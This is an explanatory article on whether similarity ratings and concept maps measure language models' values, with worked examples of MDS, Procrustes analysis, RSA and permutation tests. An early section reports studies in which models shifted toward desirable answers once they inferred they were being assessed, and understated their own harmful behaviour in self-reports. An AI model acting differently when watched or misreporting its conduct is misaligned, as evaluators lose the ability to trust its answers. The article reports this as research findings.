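# Do similarity ratings and concept maps measure the values of language models?

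## What are similarity-based probes, and what are they said to measure?

A similarity-based probe is a test that infers how a language model organises concepts from how similarly it treats them. The simplest version is a rating task. A researcher asks a language model how alike "loyalty" and "obedience" are on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar), then repeats the question for every other pair on a list of values. The answers fill a similarity matrix, a table with one score for each pair. A standard statistical method, multidimensional scaling (MDS), turns the matrix into a concept map, which places similar concepts close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

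Some researchers treat such maps as evidence of what a model values, but it is not obvious that the maps can be read this way. If a model rates the similarity of loyalty and obedience at 80, we learn something about how it handles those two words, but not whether it would advise a soldier to obey an order that betrays his comrades.

The task comes from psychology. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 109 psychology students to rate the similarity of pairs of values on a slider from 0 to 100. They used 16 values, including obedience, freedom, wealth and social justice. This made 120 pairs. The full list of 57 values would have made 1,596, and the researchers expected boredom to spoil the answers well before the end. Boredom isn't a problem with a language model, which is part of the method's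 appeal.

### Why ask about likeness?

The direct way to find out what a model values is to ask it, but the way developers train models makes the answer hard to interpret. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe two phases of training in *Large language model psychometrics*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow prompts (the instructions and questions that people type in), which is called instruction tuning, and to behave in ways that people approve of. A model trained this way will have a ready answer to "Do you value honesty?", but the answer may reflect what developers rewarded more than anything that governs the model's conduct elsewhere.

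There is some evidence for the worry. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) summarises work by Salecha and colleagues, who found that older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 shifted their answers towards desirable traits once they had seen enough questions to infer that someone was assessing them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. Direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at only 0.04 on average, and the models understated the harm they did. Asking the less direct question of which of two situations would be more likely to bring out the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. That is still weak, so the failure of direct questions is not by itself a reason to trust indirect ones.

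Psychologists face a similar problem with people, who often give the answer that seems acceptable or that they think the experimenter wants. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adopting the psychologists' solution, which is to use tasks that reveal associations between concepts without asking for an opinion. Similarity ratings fit that description only partly. The task does not ask the model to judge loyalty or obedience, but it still openly asks for a numerical rating, and the model can recognise it as a test. It is an indirect test of values because it infers an attitude from a task that does not ask about that attitude. However, an indirect task does not necessarily reveal an *implicit* attitude, as *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) cautions.

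The other attraction is that the tools existed long before language models. Psychologists used similarity judgments to study how people organise colours, musical pitches, numbers and word meanings. Ku and colleagues give the colour wheel as the standard case, in which people judge how alike pairs of colours are and the pattern of their answers produces the wheel. The word "similar" is vague on purpose, because the psychologist hopes to learn which features participants choose to compare.

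Researchers could use this method on models almost unchanged. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) gave similarity tasks to people and to models. In one task, participants answered "How similar are these two things?" on a seven-point scale for all 435 pairs of 30 tools and reptiles. Readers might mistake a map of such ratings for a record of the model's own values only when the items on it are values.

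Some probes measure similarity without ratings. A triplet task shows the model three concepts and asks for the odd one out, or which of two is closer to the third. Researchers with access to a model's workings can instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. From these they can derive a value vector, a direction that separates text expressing a value, such as security, from text that does not express it or that opposes it. Two value vectors count as alike if they point in similar directions, which researchers usually measure by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for opposites). Researchers can also compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts and come from models built for that purpose. All of these methods produce a similarity matrix. Outsiders cannot see the activations of many commercial models,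 however, so they have only those models' answers to work with.

### Value concepts and value priorities

Two sisters might agree that loyalty and obedience are similar, since both can involve putting one's own wishes second, even if one sister admires both qualities and the other distrusts them. The sisters share these value *concepts*, because they understand the words and the relation between them in the same way. They differ in their value *priorities*, or which values they put first when values conflict.

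The best-known theory of human values covers both the priorities people give to values and the relations among them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses. The rows below list them in order around what is commonly called the Schwartz circle, so the last value is next to the first.

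| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
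| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

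The motives behind two values become less similar and conflict more as the distance between the values on the circle grows. Someone pursuing personal success may well gain authority over others in the process, so achievement is next to power. The same pursuit can get in the way of helping people who need it, so achievement is opposite benevolence. Of the four higher-order groups, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Conformity and tradition are so close that Schwartz (2022) puts them in a single wedge, with tradition on the outer edge.

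The boundaries between neighbouring values are partly a matter of convenience. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) stress that the circle is a continuum, like a colour wheel, and divide it into 19 narrower values instead of ten.

Under these definitions, loyalty to friends falls under benevolence, and obedience to a parent or boss falls under conformity. Benevolence and conformity are in different higher-order groups but are near each other on the circle. Schwartz notes that both support cooperation, but people act on benevolence from an inner motive and on conformity to avoid trouble for themselves. A fairly high similarity score for loyalty and obedience would therefore be consistent with the theory, as would a low score for obedience and independence.

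The two sides of that comparison use different data. *Value Faces* (2026) notes that psychologists established the circle from how value priorities vary together across people. Respondents in those studies rate how important each value is to them. They don't judge whether power resembles achievement. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues ran their slider experiment because earlier work had concentrated on motives and had not mapped how people understand the values as concepts. Both kinds of study can produce pictures that look the same, but the first requires priority ratings from many people, while a single respondent can supply the judgments of meaning used in the second.

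The circle also doesn't determine which values a person ranks highest, so someone who puts tradition first and someone who puts adventure first can both fit it. Schwartz reports evidence for the structure from samples in 67 nations, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) extends the evidence for the theory to 82 countries, but the same research finds that individuals differ substantially in their priorities.

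A test of priorities has to make values compete. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 35 people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. The top column holds only eight statements, so anyone who promotes one must demote another. Language models ranked the same 140 statements, and a fixed rule assigned the ranks to columns. The researchers used the results to derive a priority ordering and a spatial arrangement of the statements, which they call a relational geometry. This arrangement is based on the rankings, not on similarity judgments. Papers on the values of models use "value structure" for arrangements based on either kind of data, so readers have to check which kind each paper used.

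### Reliability and validity

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a property that, unlike height, researchers cannot measure directly, such as intelligence, shyness or the importance someone attaches to tradition. Researchers need evidence that a test of a construct works, and they use the same terms for that evidence whether they are testing a person or a model.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. If a model scores "loyalty and obedience" at 80 but "obedience and loyalty" at 30, neither score is very trustworthy. Ye and colleagues point out that psychologists can usually assume a human subject is fairly stable and look for the fault in the test. A model's answers may shift with small changes of context, so an unstable score could come from a poor test, an unstable subject or both.

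*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A reliable test can lack it, as a bathroom scale would if used to measure honesty. Part of the evidence for construct validity comes from comparing the test with others. *Convergent validity* means agreement with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity* means lack of agreement with measures of different properties. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) combines the two by requiring that results correlate with, and only with, tests of similar phenomena. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the pair as the core of construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl first formulated it in 1955. A concept map would have convergent validity if ratings and triplet tasks produced much the same arrangement. It would have discriminant validity if that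 arrangement did not simply reproduce something else, such as valence, which is how good or bad each word seems overall.

*Predictive validity* is how well a test predicts behaviour outside the test. A map that is supposed to reveal a model's priorities should help to predict what the model does when two values conflict.

### Three readings of a concept map

Researchers draw three different conclusions from concept maps, and each needs its own evidence.

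The most modest interpretation, the *organisation reading*, is that the map shows how the model organises concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses this reading. It measures the cosine similarities between directions for moral concepts and treats them as a structure that the models formed from patterns in text. The reading assumes that the model has a single arrangement of concepts and uses it across different tasks. To support this, researchers would need to recover much the same map after changing the wording and the method, and to show that the map results from the meanings of the concepts rather than from some simpler property of the words.

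On the *knowledge reading*, the map shows what the model knows about human values. "Knows" here can mean just that the model's answers or activations carry accurate information about how people relate values to one another. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares directions inside models with the Schwartz circle and interprets the correspondence as "structured value semantics". Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, compare embeddings of questionnaire items with the structure of people's answers. To support this reading, the map needs to match human data on the same concepts more closely than chance or simple word statistics would predict. However, a model trained on the large published literature about Schwartz's theory might reproduce the circle by recalling the theory, which would show knowledge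 of psychology and perhaps not much more.

The *priority reading* makes the strongest claim, that the map shows the model's own priorities. This need not mean that the model has feelings. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for models only to describe systematic patterns in their output, and a model's priorities can likewise be defined as the values that its answers and actions favour when values conflict. The reading has some appeal because closeness on the human circle reflects shared motives, so closeness on a model's map might too. Supporting it would require evidence that maps differ between models with different priorities, and that these differences predict which value each model favours in a conflict.

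It is easy to confuse how a model organises value concepts with what it knows about human values or which values it prioritises. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) derive value vectors for Schwartz's ten values and compute the cosine similarity of each pair to explore the "overall value structure within the LLM", which appears to be a question about organisation. Where the pattern resembles Schwartz's groups, they infer that the model has some understanding of human values, but rightly add that it may still hold no consistent set of values of its own. Where the pattern departs from the theory, they infer a conflict with human understanding that could lead to ethical and social risks. This warning assumes that the way a model arranges value concepts affects what it does, which the cosine similarities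 alone do not show.

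## How is a map of value concepts made?

To make a concept map, a researcher chooses the concepts and a way of scoring how alike each pair is, averages the scores, converts them into distances and arranges the concepts on a page. Usually the researcher then compares the result with human data. Each choice involves an assumption, and a small invented example shows most of them. It uses four of Schwartz's values: benevolence (B), universalism (U), power (P) and achievement (A).

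### Choosing the concepts

A list of n concepts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each concept has n − 1 partners, and dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice. Four values make 6 pairs, Schwartz's ten make 45, and the full list of 57 makes 1,596, which were too many for human raters. Instead of having people rate every pair, Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues had them sort the 57 values into piles or drag them around a screen so that similar ones ended up close together.

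Researchers don't need these shortcuts when the raters are models. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. That took a million questions per model, which cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per question, asking about all 1,596 pairs of values in both orders would cost about 50 cents. Money is therefore rarely a good reason to use a short list, and short lists have a statistical drawback that the example will show.

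The wording of the list also matters. "Universalism" isn't an everyday word, and Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues put a short definition beside each of the ten broad values they had people compare. Definitions make it more likely that everyone is judging the same concept, but respondents can then compare the wording of the definitions instead. Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell (2013), in *Examining Similarity Structure*, recommend including several items of the same type to see whether they fall in the same part of the map. For example, a single point labelled "benevolence" can't show whether "helpful", "loyal" and "forgiving" would be far apart.

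### Collecting the scores

In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) had models rate the similarity of all 2,211 pairs of 67 everyday words, such as "cow" and "phone", from 0 to 100. They took the human ratings from an existing set, in which eight people had rated the same pairs. Pairwise rating assumes that a respondent uses the scale consistently, so that a 70 early in the session means the same as a 70 near the end. Averaging several people's ratings also assumes that they all mean roughly the same thing by 70.

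Triplet tasks don't need a rating scale, because the answer is a choice, not a number. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models with people by asking which of two concepts is closer to a third. With odd-one-out questions, a researcher can fill a similarity matrix by counting how often each pair remains after the third concept is chosen as the odd one out. This takes many more questions than rating pairs, because 57 values make 29,260 different triplets.

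Neither format specifies what kind of similarity counts. Most people in the data that Linhardt and colleagues used matched "cat" with "meow", but all the models that had only been pre-trained matched it with "rat". Both answers are reasonable, since the first is based on association and the second on category. Because "similar" is deliberately left vague, a single score doesn't show what the respondent was comparing.

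With embeddings or activations there is no question to ask. The researcher obtains a vector for each concept and computes the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Dividing by the lengths assumes that only direction carries meaning, and the formula weights all entries equally. Anyone working with activations must also choose a layer (one of the successive stages of the model's computation) and a way to extract the value vectors.

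Another problem with raw cosines is that texts of the same kind resemble one another in ways unrelated to their subject. Pellert and colleagues embedded 57 questionnaire items, all sentences about what is important to somebody. The raw embeddings did not produce the negative scores that the Schwartz circle requires for opposed values, so they subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Steering Geometry* with value vectors for 20 values.

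This step, called centring, can greatly change the cosine between two vectors. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0). Subtracting it removes the large component they share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Researchers often want to centre the vectors, which means subtracting the list's average vector from each one, but the negative scores that result need careful reading. Centred vectors always add up to zero, so at least one pair must have a negative cosine. Even a list of 20 synonyms for kindness would produce some negative scores, so the informative part is which pairs have them. Adding or removing one value also changes the similarity scores of all the others, because it changes the average.

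### Averaging the answers

A single answer can be unreliable, so researchers usually ask more than once. Marjieh and colleagues ask the model about each pair in both orders and average the two answers. This makes the matrix symmetric, as MDS requires, and treats any difference between the orders as noise. The scores of 80 and 30 in the earlier example of loyalty and obedience average to 55, a score the model never gave. The gap between the two scores is worth reporting alongside the average, as a measure of reliability.

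The benefit of repeating a question depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely answer, so asking again adds little. Ogg and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and ran the word task 24 times per model, each time addressing the model as a different participant, such as "Ms. Olson". GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.74, and at 0.76 when the researchers left out the invented names. Changing the temperature barely affected GPT-4's correlation, which stayed between 0.69 and 0.70 at settings from 0.01 to 1.5.

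However, the models that agreed best with the human average gave far more uniform answers than the eight human raters did. The 24 runs therefore seem better treated as repeated measurements of one respondent than as answers from 24 people. They can show that the respondent is consistent, but they can't represent a varied population.

Shinkareva and colleagues warn that an average over people may not represent any of them if they have little in common.

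Suppose a researcher has averaged the answers for the four values, and the table below shows the results. Rank 1 is the least similar pair and rank 6 is the most similar.

| Pair | Human score | Model score | Human rank | Model rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BU | 85 | 90 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| BP | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| BA | 30 | 35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| UP | 15 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
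| UA | 25 | 40 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| PA | 75 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

### Drawing the map

MDS needs dissimilarities, so the researcher has to convert the similarity scores. With ratings out of 100, they can subtract each score from 100, which puts the human distance between benevolence and universalism at 15. With cosines, they can subtract each score from 1 and either use the result or take its square root, and the data don't show which is right. For cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, subtraction gives distances of 0.1 and 0.4, so the second pair is four times as far apart as the first. Taking the square root gives 0.32 and 0.63, so the second pair is only twice as far apart.

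This matters for metric MDS, which uses the sizes of the dissimilarities. Ordinal MDS uses only their order, which both conversions preserve. Researchers who study judgments usually prefer ordinal MDS because they have little reason to believe that a drop from 90 to 80 means the same as a drop from 30 to 20.

The computer starts from some layout of the points and shifts them to reduce a measure of misfit called stress. In 1964 Kruskal, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, complained that most existing methods had been vague about how distances on the map should correspond to the dissimilarities in the data. Stress makes the correspondence exact. NCSS's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a software manual, gives the formula as

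stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

where d is the distance that the data call for, d̂ is the distance on the map, and the sums run over all pairs. Zero is a perfect fit.

One layout for the human scores, found by hand, puts B at (0, 7.5), U at (0, −7.5), A at (70, 7.5) and P at (85, −12.5). In the order of the table, the target distances are 15, 90, 70, 85, 75 and 25, and the distances on the map are 15, 87.3, 70, 85.1, 71.6 and 25. The squared errors add up to about 19 and the squared target distances to 26,700, so the stress is √(19/26,700), or about 0.03. The fit is perfect by the ordinal standard, because the six map distances are in the same order as the targets.

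A perfect ordinal fit means very little with four concepts, because the map only has to reproduce the order of six distances. Shinkareva and colleagues note that the order of the dissimilarities determines the distances only when there are relatively many items. Adding dimensions also improves the fit automatically, and n concepts can reach zero stress in n − 1 dimensions. No statistical test determines how many dimensions to use. People who map values nearly always choose two, partly because a two-dimensional map fits on a page and partly because Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle.

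What counts as low stress depends on the number of concepts. In two dimensions, Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues looked for stress below 0.13 with ten values and below 0.24 with 16, and their maps had stress of about 0.04 and 0.14. They also point out that low stress shows only that a two-dimensional map fits the data, and that the values could still be arranged quite differently from what Schwartz's theory predicts.

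*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses principal component analysis instead of MDS to draw its map. This method works on the vectors themselves and finds the plane that preserves as much of their spread as possible. For ten value directions, the best plane kept 72.5% of the variance. The map therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the variation between the values, and two values that look close on it may be some way apart in a direction it doesn't show.

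### Comparing two maps

Rotating, shifting or flipping an MDS map leaves every distance between its points unchanged, so two maps with the same content can look quite different. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and, where necessary, reflects one map until its points lie as close as possible to the corresponding points on the other. Most versions also rescale the maps to a common size. A correlation-like score then measures how well the maps match, with 1 for a perfect match.

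Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues obtained a score of 0.86 for their 16 values and, for the ten broad values, scores of 0.89 in Britain and 0.92 in Brazil. For the target, they estimated positions by eye from Schwartz's published map and gave all the values in one higher-order group the same position. A high score therefore shows that values landed in the right quarter of the circle, but not that they were in the right order within it.

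The meaning of a match also depends on which human map is the target. Pellert and colleagues fitted their embedding map to a human map from 49 countries and found that the coordinates had similarities of 0.88 along one axis and 0.82 along the other, which is a "fair" match by the usual conventions. But their human map is based on priority ratings, so the embedding map matches the pattern of human priorities, not human judgments of similarity.

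In the worked example, placing B at (0, −5), U at (0, 5), A at (60, 5) and P at (78, −4) puts all six of the model's distances in the right order. After Procrustes fitting, this layout's match with the human map is high, at 0.97, even though four of the six pairs have different ranks for the people and the model. The score is high mainly because both maps have one cluster on the left and another on the right, with a long gap between them.

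A researcher can avoid the distortions of drawing a map by comparing the two similarity matrices directly. This method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), came to the study of language models from neuroscience. Both matrices are symmetric, so the researcher takes only the upper triangle of each, lists the scores in the same order and correlates the lists. The researcher must leave out the diagonal, which compares each concept with itself. Any two respondents agree on those scores, so including them would raise the correlation in the example from 0.89 to 0.97.

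Researchers usually compare two sets of ratings with Spearman's correlation, which uses only their ranks. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommends rank correlations because there is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relation between two sets of dissimilarities. A model whose ratings all fall between 60 and 90 can still have a perfect rank correlation with people who use the whole scale. But ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so a difference of one point can count as much as a difference of forty.

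When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs and d is now the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences in the table sum to 4 and m is 6, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89.

### Could the match be luck?

A correlation of 0.89 would be strong evidence of agreement if it rested on enough independent observations. But the six pairs here aren't independent, because they come from only four concepts, each of which appears in three pairs. If the model takes "power" to mean electricity, three of its six scores will be wrong. On a list of 57 values, one misunderstood word would affect 56 scores.

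A permutation test takes account of this by shuffling the concepts rather than the individual scores. The researcher keeps the model's matrix intact but reassigns the labels, so that the scores for benevolence might now count as scores for power, and then recalculates the correlation with the human matrix. If the model's arrangement were unrelated to the human one, the true labels should give a correlation no higher than a typical shuffle does. The p-value is the proportion of labellings, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the true labels do.

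Four labels have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements, and two of them give a correlation of 0.89 or more. One is the true labelling. The other swaps benevolence and universalism, which puts the model's ranks in exactly the human order and gives a correlation of 1. So p = 2/24 = 0.083, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Even a perfect match would only have lowered p to 1/24, or 0.042.

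Treating the six pairs as independent would make the match between the model's order and the human order look much more statistically significant than it is. Six scores have 720 possible orders, and 12 of them match the human order at least as well as the model's does, so p would be 12/720, or 0.017, which is a fifth of the correct figure.

The 24 arrangements also show that the model and the people agree in the example mostly because both separate concern for others from personal success. Eight arrangements keep the four values in the same two pairs, benevolence with universalism and power with achievement, and all eight have correlations of at least 0.43. None of the other 16 has a correlation above 0.37. The model and the people differ on finer distinctions, such as whether achievement is closer to benevolence or to universalism.

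Longer lists help a great deal because they have more arrangements. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, since six have only 720 arrangements, and their software required at least 20. Schwartz's ten values have about 3.6 million arrangements, so a small p-value is possible. When a list has too many arrangements to try them all, researchers take a random sample. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, a neuroscience paper, used 5,000 shuffles. To prevent a p-value of zero, its formula adds one to the number of shuffles that did at least as well as the original arrangement and one to the total.

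Studies of value maps don't always take this precaution. Abootorabi and colleagues compare a matrix of cosines for 20 values with a theoretical one that spaces the values evenly around the Schwartz circle, 18 degrees apart. Their best correlation is 0.51, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³. Their p-values match what the standard formula gives for 190 independent observations, but the 190 pairs come from only 20 values. Pellert and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between their embedding matrix and the human one, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.80, which likewise matches the standard formula for 171 independent pairs. Both correlations would probably still be significant in a permutation test, but the published p-values and interval overstate how precisely the correlations are known.

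Also, passing the test shows only that two matrices are related. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation in the data a "very low bar" for a model. They recommend testing several rival explanations against one another to see which does best.

### How high could the score go?

People disagree about which values are alike, and their answers contain noise, so even a perfect account of human judgment would not correlate perfectly with each person's ratings. Nili and colleagues call the best attainable score the noise ceiling and estimate it from the agreement among the human raters. They get an upper bound by correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's, which slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own answers. They get a lower bound by leaving that person out of the average.

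If the bounds are 0.60 and 0.70, a model whose average correlation with the individual raters is 0.65 is doing about as well as the data can show, and only better human data could reveal any remaining faults. If the bounds are 0.90 and 0.95, the same 0.65 means that the model misses much of what the raters agree on.

The ceiling applies only to comparisons of the same kind. Ogg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between GPT-4o and the average of eight people. Because averaging removes much of the noise, this figure can't be compared directly with the modest agreement between one person and another, and it doesn't show that the model's ratings are more human than a person's. When the researchers compared single runs of the models with single people, they found only moderate agreement.

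Triplet tasks have a ceiling too. In the data that Linhardt and colleagues used, the average person agreed with the majority on 82% of triplets. Several models scored about the same, and one, Gemma 2 9B, scored 83%. A model can beat the average person simply by choosing the majority answer more reliably than most people do.

A comparison with the theoretical circle involves no human raters, so it has no ceiling of this kind, and a figure like 0.51 is hard to judge. People don't all reproduce the circle either. When Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues had 152 people arrange the 57 values on a screen, 90 of the layouts matched Schwartz's structure significantly and 62 did not. By this standard, a model that exactly copied one of those 62 people would appear not to organise values as humans do.

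## Does knowing which values are alike show which values are held?

Knowing which values are alike doesn't by itself show which values are held. A similarity matrix scores each pair of values, and those scores don't determine each value's position in a priority ordering.

### Same map, opposite priorities

Suppose two models, X and Y, give identical answers to every similarity question about benevolence, universalism, power and achievement. Both rate the similarity of benevolence and universalism at 90, that of power and achievement at 80, and that of each of the four mixed pairs between 10 and 40. Their concept maps are therefore identical too. A researcher then measures, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much weight each model gives each value when the values conflict.

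| Value | Weight in model X | Weight in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 9 | 1 |
| Universalism | 8 | 2 |
| Achievement | 3 | 7 |
| Power | 1 | 9 |

A user asks models X and Y whether to spend Saturday helping a friend move house or preparing for a promotion interview. X recommends helping the friend, and Y recommends preparing for the interview. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the similarity matrix, because both models have the same one. The matrix is compatible with all 24 possible rankings of the four values.

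A model might treat two values as alike because it gives them similar weight, but even a similarity matrix built entirely from differences in weight would not show which values came first. Y's weights are X's weights subtracted from 10, so the gap between any two values is the same size in both models. For example, benevolence is one point from universalism and eight points from power in both.

Schwartz's circle has the same limitation. It is based on correlations between importance ratings, and correlations ignore averages. If everyone had rated power two points higher, power would have risen in the ranking, but its correlations with the other values would have stayed the same (as long as nobody reached the top of the scale). If every respondent had reversed all their answers, rating their most important values least important, the circle would not have changed. The circle shows which priorities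 tend to go together in a population, but finding out which ones people hold requires the ratings themselves.

Similarity judgments could still help predict priorities without logically determining them, just as height helps predict weight. Testing this requires data, and the best data so far come from people.

### Do people's maps match their priorities?

Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues ran seven studies in Britain and Brazil, with nine samples totalling 1,086 people. All the studies were about what values mean, but they used different tasks. The table shows how closely the results of each task matched Schwartz's circle, measured by a Procrustes score.

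| Task | People | Fit to the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 values | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten broad values | 111 (Britain), 69 (Brazil) | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Rate 57 values against the ten broad values | 156 | 0.80 |
| Rate 57 values against the four higher-order groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place 57 values on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 (Britain), 86 (Brazil) | 0.73, 0.72 |
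| Sort 57 values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange 57 values on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |

All of these matches are statistically significant, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. The target has only four positions, so 57 scattered points can't match it as closely as ten can. Some tasks also had Schwartz's theory built into them. Participants often compared values with his own categories, and they read a summary of his theory before placing values on his two dimensions. In pile sorting and screen arrangement, people could group the values as they liked, and the scores were 0.49 and 0.71.

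The map made from the piles departed most clearly from the circle. It had one long dimension instead of four quarters, with self-transcendence and conservation values mixed together at one end and self-enhancement and openness values at the other. This arrangement still makes sense because it separates values that concern other people from values that concern oneself. The researchers think the format may be partly responsible, because some people make only a few large piles, which loses finer distinctions.

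When British participants placed the 57 values on Schwartz's dimensions, they put eight on the wrong side. Six of these were self-transcendence values, including wisdom, inner harmony and true friendship. The researchers point out that wisdom can also be useful for one's own career.

The screen task is the most informative here because the same 152 people also rated how important each value was to them. The researchers made one map from the arrangements and another from the correlations between their importance ratings. The two maps matched at 0.74, so meaning and motivation seem to follow similar patterns across a group of people. But neither map ranks the values, so the match can't show what anyone's priorities were.

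The researchers also tested this more directly by checking whether the importance people gave to each of the ten broad values predicted how closely their own arrangement followed Schwartz's circle. None of the values did so significantly. Education did, with a correlation of 0.28, perhaps because more educated participants understood the value words better. As far as this sample can show, people who prized power were about as likely to produce the standard arrangement as people who prized benevolence. People's priorities may still affect some other feature of their arrangements.

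Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, tested whether the values in a pair are closer in importance when they are closer in meaning. In one experiment, 48 students rated the importance of both values in a pair and later rated how closely the two were related in meaning. As expected, more closely related values tended to have a smaller gap in importance, but the correlation was −0.26, so relatedness accounted for only about 7% of the variance in the gaps.

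The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the students' four-point scales were coarse and opposites such as freedom and obedience can also count as related in meaning. However, distance on Schwartz's circle was no more closely related to the gap in importance. The correlation was 0.07 in this experiment and 0.14 in an earlier one, which is at most 2% of the variance.

Two maps can match at 0.74 even though closeness on them indicates little about how much two values differ in importance. Neighbours on the circle rise and fall together across people but can have very different averages. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses a human benchmark covering 53,472 people. Relative to each person's average rating, achievement scores 0.08, caring for people close to oneself scores 0.79, and dominance over others scores −1.40. Dominance, a form of power,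 is next to achievement on the circle, while caring, a form of benevolence, is opposite it. Yet achievement is about twice as far from dominance in average importance as it is from caring.

Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, the team behind the seven studies, later extended the method from values to actions in *Mental Representations of Values and Behaviors* (2021). They used 40 behaviours that people had suggested as examples of the ten values, such as skydivers jumping from a plane and priests giving sermons. When 123 people rated how similar each behaviour was to each value, the resulting map matched the circle with a score of 0.79. The score was 0.71 when 113 others placed the behaviours on Schwartz's two dimensions, and 0.59 when 131 people compared the behaviours only with one another, in a task that didn't mention values.

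It is hard to predict conduct from a map of value words, largely because one action can express several values. "Teachers disciplining students at school" was originally an example of power, but it appeared among the conservation behaviours in two of the three studies. Even people who agree about the words may disagree about which value an action serves.

Coelho and colleagues give a good human example of the difference between concepts and priorities. Someone who becomes disappointed with their religion and leaves it will probably care less about tradition. But they will presumably still judge a church wedding and a sermon to be very similar to tradition, because they haven't forgotten what tradition means.

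### How much of the circle comes from wording?

There are two possible explanations for why people's maps of meaning match their maps of importance. People may understand values partly through the motives behind them, or their importance ratings may depend on what the words mean. Pakizeh and colleagues describe how the second could happen. A respondent might consult their own motives only for the first value or two on a questionnaire and work out the remaining answers from the meanings of the words. Having rated "ambitious" as very important, they would rate "successful" highly because the two words mean similar things. The answers would then form a circle because of what the words mean, even if the respondent never considered how much most of the values mattered to them.

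Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, tested how far wording alone could explain the results of workplace surveys. In their example, someone who agrees that today is Monday will almost certainly agree that tomorrow is Tuesday. Similarly, someone who says "I like to work here" will probably also say "I do not want to quit this job". The correlation between the two answers may show little more than that the respondent understands the language.

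The researchers used two kinds of text algorithm to score how similar each pair of survey questions was in meaning. One learned how words are used from newspapers, business magazines and press releases, and the other used a lexical database compiled by linguists. In regressions on samples of 1,649, 255 and 981 employees, these scores explained 79%, 53% and 47% of the variance in the correlations between employees' answers to the questions.

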